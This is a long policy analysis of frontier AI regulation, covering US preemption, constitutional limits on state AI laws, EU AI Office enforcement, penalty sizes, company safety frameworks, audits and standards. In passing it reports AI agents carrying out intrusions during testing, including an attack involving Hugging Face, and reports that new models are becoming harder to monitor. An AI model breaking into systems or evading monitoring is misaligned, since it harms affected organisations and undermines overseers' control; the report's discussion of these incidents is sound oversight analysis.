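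For example, the July bill requires large developers to hire an outside auditor once a year to check that they have followed their own frameworks. If a state required the same audit every six months, section 9(b) as introduced would preempt the state rule because it adds an audit obligation. The floor would allow the rule, and a developer could obey both laws by commissioning two audits a year.

Other rules are harder to rank. A state might require an audit only every two years but tell the auditor to judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, which the July bill requires only for very large developers. For other large developers, the state's audit would be more thorough than the federal one but less frequent. If a court compared the laws as a whole, it would have to decide whether thoroughness or frequency matters more. If it compared them duty by duty, the developer would undergo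 the federal compliance audit every year and the state's adequacy audit every two years. The revised bill should specify the second method, because the developer can meet both duties and the judge doesn't have to decide which is safer.

A federal floor that lets states set stricter rules would deny the industry most of what it hoped to gain, because companies would still have to follow the strictest state's rules and would have a federal regulator as well. As a compromise, Congress could let federal rules displace state rules only once the federal rules are in force and at least as strict, and set a date to review the arrangement. Developers would eventually get a single standard, and state rules would still protect the public until then.

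The coming Democratic majorities make a floor more likely than it was in July. But Keith reports that neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive AI law within a year.

### Interstate commerce and *National Pork Producers v. Ross*

Even without a federal statute, the Constitution limits how far states can interfere with interstate trade, a rule known as the dormant Commerce Clause. A state may not favour its own businesses over those of other states, and a court may strike down even a neutral law if its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

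The Supreme Court considered these limits in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* in 2023. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers in Iowa would bear much of the cost. The pork producers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere. All nine justices rejected that rule, and the Court upheld the dismissal of the case. The justices disagreed about the balancing test, but six thought courts should keep it.

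SB 53 looks easier to defend than the pork law. It treats developers from every state alike, and several of the largest are Californian. Writing a safety framework costs a company like Google a far smaller share of its revenue than rebuilding barns costs a farmer, and the company can use the same document everywhere. xAI's complaint that a single affected resident was enough to trigger Colorado's law is also weaker after *Ross*, because California's pork law applied to every sale in the state.

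A state licence for training would be more vulnerable. If California required one from a company that trains and uses its model only in Texas and has no customers, staff or offices in California, it would be regulating conduct wholly outside its borders. In *Ross* the Court distinguished an earlier case about a law that reached out-of-state transactions with no connection to the regulating state. California would have a better argument against a developer that has offices in San Francisco or sells other models to Californians, though a court might still find that delaying a national training run was an excessive burden.

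Models that a company only uses internally are thus hard for American states to regulate, as they are for the EU, though for a different legal reason. Congress could solve this by regulating the training itself under its commerce power, or by authorising state laws that would otherwise burden interstate trade too much. Courts require such authorisation to be unmistakably clear, so a floor clause that merely left stricter state laws in place might not be enough.

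### Can a state make a developer publish a safety framework?

A law that makes a company publish information regulates the company's speech, and the First Amendment protects companies as well as people. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that a disclosure law's chances of surviving a constitutional challenge depend on which of three tests a court applies.

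The easiest First Amendment test for a state to pass comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe other costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose that. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the duty is reasonably related to a substantial government interest and isn't unduly burdensome. The *Central Hudson* test for commercial speech is harder to pass, because the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. Under strict scrutiny, the usual test when a law compels speech, the state needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and it seldom wins.

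In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required in anti-abortion pregnancy centres, because abortion was a controversial topic. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, went further in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) and blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they dealt with categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny because the law made companies take positions on disputed political topics, but it suggested that a state could require them to disclose their existing policies.

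That distinction helps SB 53. A developer that writes "we test every model for help with biological weapons before release" is describing its own policy. The developer chooses its own thresholds and may say that it considers the risk of catastrophe negligible.

The duty to publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments is easier to attack. The Ninth Circuit also blocked a law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children, because it required businesses to "opine on" harmful content. A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise forces it to give an opinion on a danger that experts dispute. Courts have struck down cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. California's best reply is that those warnings made companies repeat the state's opinion, whereas a developer reports its own conclusions,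 and that the danger comes from what the model can do, not from lawful content that the state dislikes. Incident reports and summaries about internal use should be easier to defend, because they go confidentially to a state office.

The first court to apply these tests to an AI transparency law refused to block it, but warned that the challenger, xAI, might still win. The law, California's AB 2013, makes developers publish summaries of their training data. In his ruling of 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal considered the summaries commercial speech because they help the public choose between models (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026)). But he applied *Central Hudson* instead of *Zauderer* and found it too early to say whether the law demanded more than necessary. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the Knight Institute, a free speech organisation, filed a brief in July arguing that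 the public needs this kind of transparency (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)). The appeal appears to be still pending.

xAI has also challenged a Minnesota law against AI tools that create fake nude images. In September a federal judge refused to block that law, mainly because the company had waited too long to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. That ruling, which xAI has appealed, offers little guidance on safety frameworks.

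The First Amendment also binds Congress, so a developer could raise the same objections to the FRONTIER Act's disclosure duties. Section 9 does not make the displacement of state laws depend on the federal duties surviving, so a successful challenge could remove the federal duties and leave the states unable to enforce theirs. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence to the bill that ends the displacement if a court strikes down the federal duties.

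### Approval before release as a restriction on speech

A licensing law raises a different problem, because its main effect is to stop a company from releasing a model. *Zauderer* might govern the test results that a developer has to disclose in its application, but not the government's power to refuse a licence. If releasing a model counts as speech, requiring a licence is a prior restraint, a rule that the speaker must get official permission first, and courts almost never allow one. The licence regulates conduct if the model is instead treated as a product whose functions can cause harm. Even in *NIFLA*, the Supreme Court accepted that states may regulate professional conduct when this incidentally affects speech.

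Courts haven't settled whether AI models and their output are protected speech. In Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death, the judge said in May 2025 that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. Publishing a model's weights may have a better claim to protection than offering access through a company's servers. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held that requiring a licence to export encryption source code was a prior restraint, but the court withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place. The comparison with weights is also imperfect, because programmers can learn much more from reading source code than from reading billions of numbers.

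The reason for a refusal would also matter. A regulator that rejects a model because it can break into computers without human help is judging what the model does. If the regulator rejected a model over its political answers, as Chinese regulators can, an American court would almost certainly strike the decision down. In *X Corp.* the judges objected even to making companies report on political topics. Rejecting a model because it gives advice on making a pathogen falls between these two cases, because the danger lies in the information. A state would have a compelling interest in preventing an epidemic, but it would have to show that a narrower measure, such as restricting only the dangerous functions, wouldn't work.

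### Old statutes and new models

If Congress doesn't act, a federal agency might try to require safety testing under a statute that predates modern AI. Two recent Supreme Court decisions make this difficult.

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to make decisions of major economic and political significance. The Environmental Protection Agency had used a rarely used part of the Clean Air Act to push electricity generation from coal towards cleaner sources. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ended a 40-year-old rule under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, although Congress can still expressly leave a matter to an agency's discretion.

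The FTC has clear authority to sue a developer that lies about its testing, because its statute bans deception. It would have much more trouble declaring every release of an unlicensed frontier model "unfair", since Congress banned unfair practices in 1938 without mentioning licensing for any industry. The FDA has a stronger legal basis for reviewing diagnostic software, because its statute covers devices intended for diagnosis.

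In 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report on training runs above 10^26 operations. The Act lets the government collect information about industries important to national defence, which gave the reporting duty some legal support, but it would have been a poor basis for requiring a licence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on it.

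The same limits apply when an agency tries to prevent regulation. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's blanket ban on state net neutrality laws. The commission had decided it lacked authority to impose such rules on broadband companies itself, so the court held that it couldn't forbid states to impose them. The FCC's statutes concern communication by wire and radio, and a company that trains a model isn't a telephone carrier. A disclosure standard issued under Executive Order 14365 would probably fail for a similar reason unless Congress gives the commission power over AI models.

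The FRONTIER Act would largely avoid these problems, because it expressly gives the Commerce Department the powers it would use. A company could still argue that a particular rule went too far, but it could not argue that Congress had never considered the question.

### The rulings and votes that could decide these questions

The Ninth Circuit's decision in *xAI v. Bonta* will matter most for the disclosure laws. If the judges uphold AB 2013 under *Zauderer*, SB 53's framework duty should be safe in California. If they apply *Central Hudson*, the state will need evidence that each required disclosure is useful and no broader than necessary. Strict scrutiny would endanger SB 53 and encourage challenges in New York and Illinois. Courts there wouldn't have to follow the Ninth Circuit, and only the Supreme Court could settle the matter nationally.

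No court has yet ruled on whether the Commerce Clause lets a state regulate a developer whose dangerous model never reaches that state. California could make a case on that question less likely by limiting its law to companies that do business there. Courts also can't rule on a requirement for approval before release until Congress or a state passes a licensing statute that someone can challenge, and none has done so.

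Only a court could settle whether a final FTC statement is valid, by ruling in a case where a company or the Justice Department relied on it against a state. Congress could make that dispute irrelevant by enacting either version of section 9(b), but courts would then have to decide what "new" or "more protective" means.

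## Whether the duties can be enforced

A legally valid duty can still go unenforced. A regulator first has to learn that a company has broken the duty. The regulator also needs staff who can judge the evidence, the power to act, and a sanction that costs the company more than compliance would. The EU has much stronger powers and sanctions than the American states, but regulators in both places get most of their information from the developers.

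### Learning of a breach

Model providers send the AI Office their frameworks, model reports and incident reports. The office also questions providers in technical compliance dialogues, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice". Since August, the office has also had other sources of information. People who work with a provider can report violations through a whistleblower tool, and businesses that build on a model can report its provider through a separate channel, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can alert the office to systemic risks.

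A business that builds on a model will notice if the provider's documentation is missing, but it can't see that the provider skipped a test. Inspectors would struggle to find rare failures by themselves. Anthropic's first search found three intrusions in 141,006 test runs. If each intrusion had been a single run, an inspector who read 1,000 runs at random would have had this chance of seeing at least one:

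1 − (1 − 3/141,006)^1,000 ≈ 2%.

Officials therefore need the company to search its own records, and they need a way to check that it searched properly. In an open letter, three research and advocacy groups asked EU leaders to build the capacity to make such checks, starting with companies' statements about their computing power and test results, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The groups pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves.

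California relies on incident reports, confidential summaries and whistleblowers to enforce SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", as Mission Local reported. The public learned the details of the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI and from METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI let investigate. OpenAI limited their investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the problem. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it can't show whether OpenAI followed its own safety framework, as SB 53 requires.

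Federal agencies have asked for more openness but have not required it. In October they published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing, and the White House called on companies to disclose incidents immediately, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

### Who judges the evidence

The AI Office had 145 staff at the end of July 2026, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission told the European Parliament that most of the safety team have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). But the team had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to a Politico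 report cited in tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*.

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that about 40 new posts would go to these two teams, bringing them to roughly 110 people. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had already called for at least 200. It put the AI Office's budget at €46.5 million, less than half the £100 million that Britain's AI Security Institute started with.

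A small team could still be enough if it had few companies to supervise. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' risk management, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. If there were ten, the safety team would have fewer than four people for each. That may be enough to read a model report critically and question the company about it, but hardly enough to repeat the company's evaluations. The office can appoint outside experts to repeat them, though Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that few evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

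SB 53 does not create a technical regulator, so California's attorney general would have to hire experts for a case that depended on the quality of a test. New York's new office could hire such experts more easily, because developers will pay its running costs.

### From an information request to a recall

Christoph describes how the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models increase in steps. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Office can demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel raises an alert, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. Article 93 lets it require the provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk, and in the most serious cases to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

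A provider that ignores an information request, or answers it misleadingly, faces the same maximum fine under Article 101 as one that breaks a safety duty, according to Mondaq. (Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% of turnover, but Article 101 makes no such distinction.)

The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported them on the 26th. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a proper summary of their training data nor joined the informal dialogues.

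In October, on the Scientific Panel's advice, the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents of 2026, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk's newsletter, the office also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By 24 November the Commission had received each company's replies to two requests, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

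The next step would be formal proceedings. Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open them as early as December, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson publicly confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. The companies could dispute whether the Act covers models under test. They could also argue that the Commission may not fine them for events before 2 August 2026, when its power to fine began. The Commission would have a safer case if it could show that a failure to assess risks had continued after that date.

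A fine could take much longer. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That law's duties took effect for the largest platforms in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Enforcement also carries political risk. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with consequences.

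The states have fewer options. SB 53 lets California's attorney general sue for a penalty, but it doesn't let officials test a model or order a company to withdraw it. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and has since brought a civil suit over OpenAI's safety procedures. If that suit relies on SB 53, it is the first known court case under the law, but it could instead rest on California's unfair competition law. No court appears to have imposed a penalty under SB 53 yet.

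Earlier, in February 2026, the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. To win such a case, a prosecutor would first have to prove what the framework required.

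### The authorities that member states have not named

National authorities, rather than the AI Office, will enforce most of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as hiring software. Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves notified bodies. On 17 June 2026 the Future of Life Institute counted nine states that had named both. Another twelve, including France and Germany, had made only partial progress, and six had named neither.

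By November, 16 of the 27 states were still late, according to a Politico report relayed by 72news.ru's *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Six had chosen no authority and ten had made only provisional decisions. Politico listed Hungary among the six, although the institute had found a Hungarian decree naming both authorities.

The Commission can take a late member state to court, starting with an infringement procedure, and the MEP Sergey Lagodinsky has asked it to do so. But the EU has in practice already given states more time by postponing the high-risk rules. Delays in setting up the authorities were one of the stated reasons, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The rules for hiring software now apply from 2 December 2027. The authorities should at least have clearer criteria by then. In October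 the EU recognised the first harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management for high-risk systems.

These gaps matter much less for frontier models, which the AI Office supervises centrally, than for the businesses and public bodies that build those models into high-risk systems.

### Eight minutes of revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's account of a securities filing. That is about $128,000 a minute. The table shows how long the company would need to earn each maximum penalty at that rate. For the EU, it assumes annual revenue of $68 billion, four times the quarterly figure.

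| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| One violation of SB 53 | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| A repeat violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| A framework 30 days late under the FRONTIER Act, if enacted | $30 million | 4 hours |
| A breach of the EU's AI Act | $2.04 billion | 11 days |

Whether a penalty deters a company also depends on what the breach saves it and how likely the regulator is to catch it. Suppose a developer with Anthropic's revenue could skip a safety test and release a model a week earlier, which would raise that week's revenue by 5%, or about $65 million. A certain penalty of $1 million wouldn't stop a company that cared only about money. The EU's maximum would deter it if the chance of a fine were above

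$65 million ÷ $2.04 billion ≈ 3%.

But regulators seldom impose the maximum fine. If the developer expected to pay a tenth of that, the chance of being fined would have to be above 32% to deter a breach. So high a chance is unlikely when officials learn of most breaches from the company itself.

The EU's ceiling on fines also depends on turnover in the preceding financial year, so it can be far too low to reflect the current revenue of a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, and four quarters at that level would give a ceiling of about $170 million.

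State consumer laws can lead to far larger penalties than SB 53 because courts may count many violations. On 21 October 2026, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for deceptive statements about privacy and other practices, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin. Meta has said it will appeal. Two days after the order, Texas sued OpenAI over statements about ChatGPT's safety. A developer may therefore face a larger penalty for making a false safety claim to millions of consumers than for breaking a promise in its framework.

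Even a small penalty can have some effect, because a ruling that a company broke its own safety framework would embarrass it in front of customers and help people suing it for damages. California could make the penalty itself matter by setting it as a share of revenue, as the EU does.

### What the companies' frameworks promise

The best evidence on what safety frameworks contain comes from Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0%, if the framework didn't mention it, to 100%, and gave firm promises higher scores than phrases such as "we may consider". Other members of the team reviewed the scores for consistency.

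The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company's decisions. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on these, and its average of 34% was the highest. OpenAI came next with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that copied the best practice from any framework for each criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore isn't due to a lack of scientific knowledge.

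Almost no framework had a process for finding kinds of risk that nobody had listed in advance. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. For loss of control, the frameworks mostly described research directions instead of working protections. Governance had the largest gap between the median (20%) and the best practice (75%). Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

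These scores support the criticism that vague promises make SB 53 hard to enforce. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework.

A company may take more or less care than its safety framework says, so the framework doesn't show how safely the company actually behaves. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a report on its evaluations, though it had promised to share the results. An earlier draft of xAI's framework set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cybersecurity tests, but the final version left them out.

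Companies also earn points for having a threshold, even if it is far too high. The rankings also depend on the method. Meta came out slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, which also considers other safety practices, scored Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped G42 write its framework, and that framework came third. They scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, written before SB 53 took effect, so its score can't be used to judge the law's influence.

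### What an outside auditor can verify

Access to confidential records would solve part of this problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance an audit could provide. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly assess a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential information and examine the whole company, including how it uses its systems internally and makes safety decisions. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

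Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the first level and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The third and fourth aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible. An auditor today could probably confirm that a company has test records and a responsible executive, but might not notice if the company withheld an unfavourable result.

Even an accurate audit can go out of date within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore call for automated monitoring between audits and new reviews after major releases or serious incidents. They also call for auditors to disclose their financial ties, and for rules to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Illinois's audit duty addresses financial ties, but an annual audit could miss that a company removed a safeguard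 in February and restored it before the auditor arrived in December.

Auditors can still catch some breaches now, such as a promised test that the company skipped. The METR and Redwood investigation also showed that outsiders can reconstruct a complicated incident from a company's records. A legal audit should go further and let auditors ask what managers knew and how they responded.

### Records that would show a change in conduct

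Dated test logs would be the most direct evidence of whether legal mandates change what companies do. They would show whether a developer began testing earlier after a duty took effect, tested models it used only internally, or held back a release because of a bad result. Records of release decisions would be just as useful, because a company can run every test and ignore the results. The AI Office can demand such records from providers, but outsiders could learn from them only if the office published at least a summary.

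Researchers could also rescore the frameworks using Stelling and colleagues' criteria. If scores rose more among companies subject to the laws than among similar companies outside them, that would suggest the laws had an effect, at least on the written frameworks. Comparing signatories of the EU's Code of Practice with Meta would provide weaker evidence, because companies chose whether to sign and one company makes a poor control group.

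California will publish its first anonymised summary of incident reports in 2027. The counts will need careful interpretation, because an increase could mean more accidents, better detection or more honest reporting. The summary would be more informative if it also gave the number of test runs the companies had searched, how long each incident had gone unnoticed, and whether the company or an outsider had found it. Illinois's audit reports, due from 2028, could then show whether the companies had fixed the faults they reported.

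## Whether the rules of different places fit together

A developer that offers one model worldwide may have to send test results and incident reports to regulators in Brussels, Sacramento and Seoul. The difficulty depends partly on whether a technical standard explains what a broad duty means in practice, how many laws in one place cover the same product, and how much the rules differ between countries.

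### Who writes the EU's standards

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the harmonised standards for the AI Act. Their members are national standards bodies. Experts from industry, universities and civil society apply through those bodies to join JTC 21, the joint committee on AI. The Commission requests the standards and sends officials to the meetings as observers. If the Commission approves a finished standard, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Following the standard creates a presumption of conformity only after that citation.

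The European Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. It says the current work is specifically about high-risk systems, so that work won't cover how a frontier developer should test a general-purpose model.

The Commission first requested the standards in 2023, before the Act was final, and they are well behind schedule. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that they had found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together. The committee also couldn't just adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, because the Commission judged that it uses "risk" in a different sense from the Act. The international standard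 deals mainly with risks to an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act deals with harm to other people.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to speed up the work. A standard could skip the final vote if national members supported it during the earlier consultation, and comments made then would wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A smaller group would finish the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members thought this could undermine consensus.

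The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers the provider's quality management system, including governance, documentation and control throughout a product's life (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). The standard on risk management was still a draft in May (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). A provider can therefore already be presumed to organise its work properly, but not yet to manage its product's risks properly.

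### The postponed dates

The EU responded to the delay by postponing the high-risk rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes the postponement to the missing standards and the late appointment of national authorities. The rules for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

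The postponement will have effects even after it ends, because the high-risk rules generally don't apply to systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. If a company sells its first copy of a hiring system in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design after the deadline without meeting the requirements. Companies therefore have a reason to release products just before the rules take effect.

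The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if more standards are late. The Commission could write its own "common specifications" in place of the standards. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

### Private authors and public law

Two judgments of the Court of Justice show why it matters who writes these standards. In *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14), an Irish builder sued a supplier over stone used under a Dublin youth centre whose floors and ceilings had cracked. The contract referred to a standard based on a European one. In 2016 the Court held that it can interpret harmonised standards because they are part of EU law, even though private organisations write them. It relied partly on the fact that the Commission supervises the process.

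In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P), two nonprofits asked the Commission for copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In 2024 the Court ruled for the nonprofits because people must be able to read the law that applies to them.

Neither judgment lets the public see who drafted a standard. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards, and asked for the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings. The Commission replied that drafts aren't part of EU law until it cites them, and that even its own officials can see only which national body appointed an expert. It also pointed to a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. That is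 some evidence of balance, but the number of experts from each group doesn't show who shaped the text, since a large company can pay staff to attend every meeting.

In her decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, case record, 2026). She still asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission could make its next request on the condition that the experts' affiliations are published. This would matter even more for a standard on frontier models, because much of the expertise is inside the few companies that would have to follow it.

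Such a standard may be a long way off. The Commission's review checklist calls for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. It would be hard to meet either condition with today's tests for dangerous capabilities.

### One medical device, several laws

Suppose a company in Lyon sells software that reads chest X-rays and drafts a diagnosis. It built the software on an American developer's general-purpose model with systemic risk, and a hospital in Madrid uses it. EU law divides the duties roughly as follows:

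| Party | Main EU laws | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models | Assess and reduce systemic risks; tell the device maker what the model can and can't do |
| Device maker | Medical Device Regulation; AI Act's high-risk rules from 2 August 2028 | Show that the software is safe and works clinically; later, also control risks such as bias |
| Hospital | GDPR, on personal data; NIS2 Directive, on cybersecurity; AI Act's duties for deployers from 2 August 2028 | Protect patients' data and the hospital's network; later, also assign trained staff to oversee the software |

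The model developer doesn't become a medical device maker just because someone else built a device on its model. The Lyon company can avoid some duplicate work by adding the AI Act's checks to its existing quality system, and one notified body can assess the device under both laws. The Omnibus requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where product law already gives equal protection, so that the matching AI Act requirement can be limited. Legislators went further for machinery by moving the AI requirements into machinery law, but they left medical devices under both laws.

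Notified bodies that already assess medical devices may, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026 without a separate designation under the AI Act. That permission ends in January 2028, about six months before the AI rules for medical devices begin. If too few bodies have their designation by then, device makers could have to wait for assessments.

The overlap causes more trouble after an incident. If an attacker tricks the software into revealing patients' records, the hospital may have to send an early warning to a cybersecurity authority within 24 hours and notify the data protection authority within 72 hours. Under the Code of Practice, the model developer may have five days to report the incident to the AI Office. If the fault also harmed a patient's health, the Lyon company would have to notify the medical device authority, usually within 15 days.

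Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) found in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* that the EU's digital laws are each well targeted but together create significant complexity. They recommended joint guidance from regulators and mutual recognition of assessments, so that a company wouldn't have to analyse the same risk twice. That seems better than removing one of the laws, because a data protection authority wouldn't check whether the software misses collapsed lungs.

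More coordination between regulators wouldn't end the device maker's dependence on the model developer. The AI Act requires the developer to provide information about its model, but not to keep the same version available. If the developer retires the version used in the Lyon company's clinical tests, the company may have to test its software again and perhaps get a new assessment. The company would be wise to secure a long supply period by contract.

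### Six sets of rules

The differences are larger between countries. The table covers the rules most relevant to developers of general-purpose models.

| Place | Threshold | Main duty | Deadline for reporting incidents | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Above 10^25 operations, as a presumption | Assess and reduce systemic risks | 2 to 15 days under the code | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
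| California | Above 10^26 operations; over $500 million in revenue for most duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
| South Korea | 10^26 operations, with further criteria | Assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life | No fixed deadline in the act | Corrective order, then up to 30 million won |
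| Japan | None | Cooperate with government policy on AI | None | None; the government can investigate and advise |
| China | No compute threshold; covers public services that could influence opinion | Register and pass a security assessment | 1 to 4 hours for larger cybersecurity incidents, under general rules | Warning, correction or suspension of the service |
| UK | None | No general AI duty; existing laws apply | No general AI deadline | Depends on the existing law |

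South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, is closer to the EU's approach than California's law is, because it requires developers to manage risks and not only to describe how they do so. But its maximum fine is about $20,000, less than Anthropic took in every ten seconds in the third quarter of 2026. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least a year. A developer that values the Korean market would worry more about its relations with the ministry than about the fine.

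Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 mainly requires the government to support AI research and use. Officials can investigate harmful cases and advise companies, but the act has no penalties. This approach may work for companies that want to stay on good terms with the government, but it may work much less well for a foreign developer with no office in Japan.

### One developer and one set of documents

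Suppose a Californian developer with $2 billion in revenue trains a model using 1.2 × 10^26 operations and wants to offer it in all six places. The model exceeds every compute threshold in the table.

The developer can use one safety framework for most of its duties. It could start with the EU code, which requires measurable risk tiers and covers large-scale manipulation, which California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out. It would then add any of California's ten topics that the framework still lacked. One of the ten topics is how the developer incorporates national and international standards, as Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. A common international standard could therefore enter Californian frameworks without a new statute.

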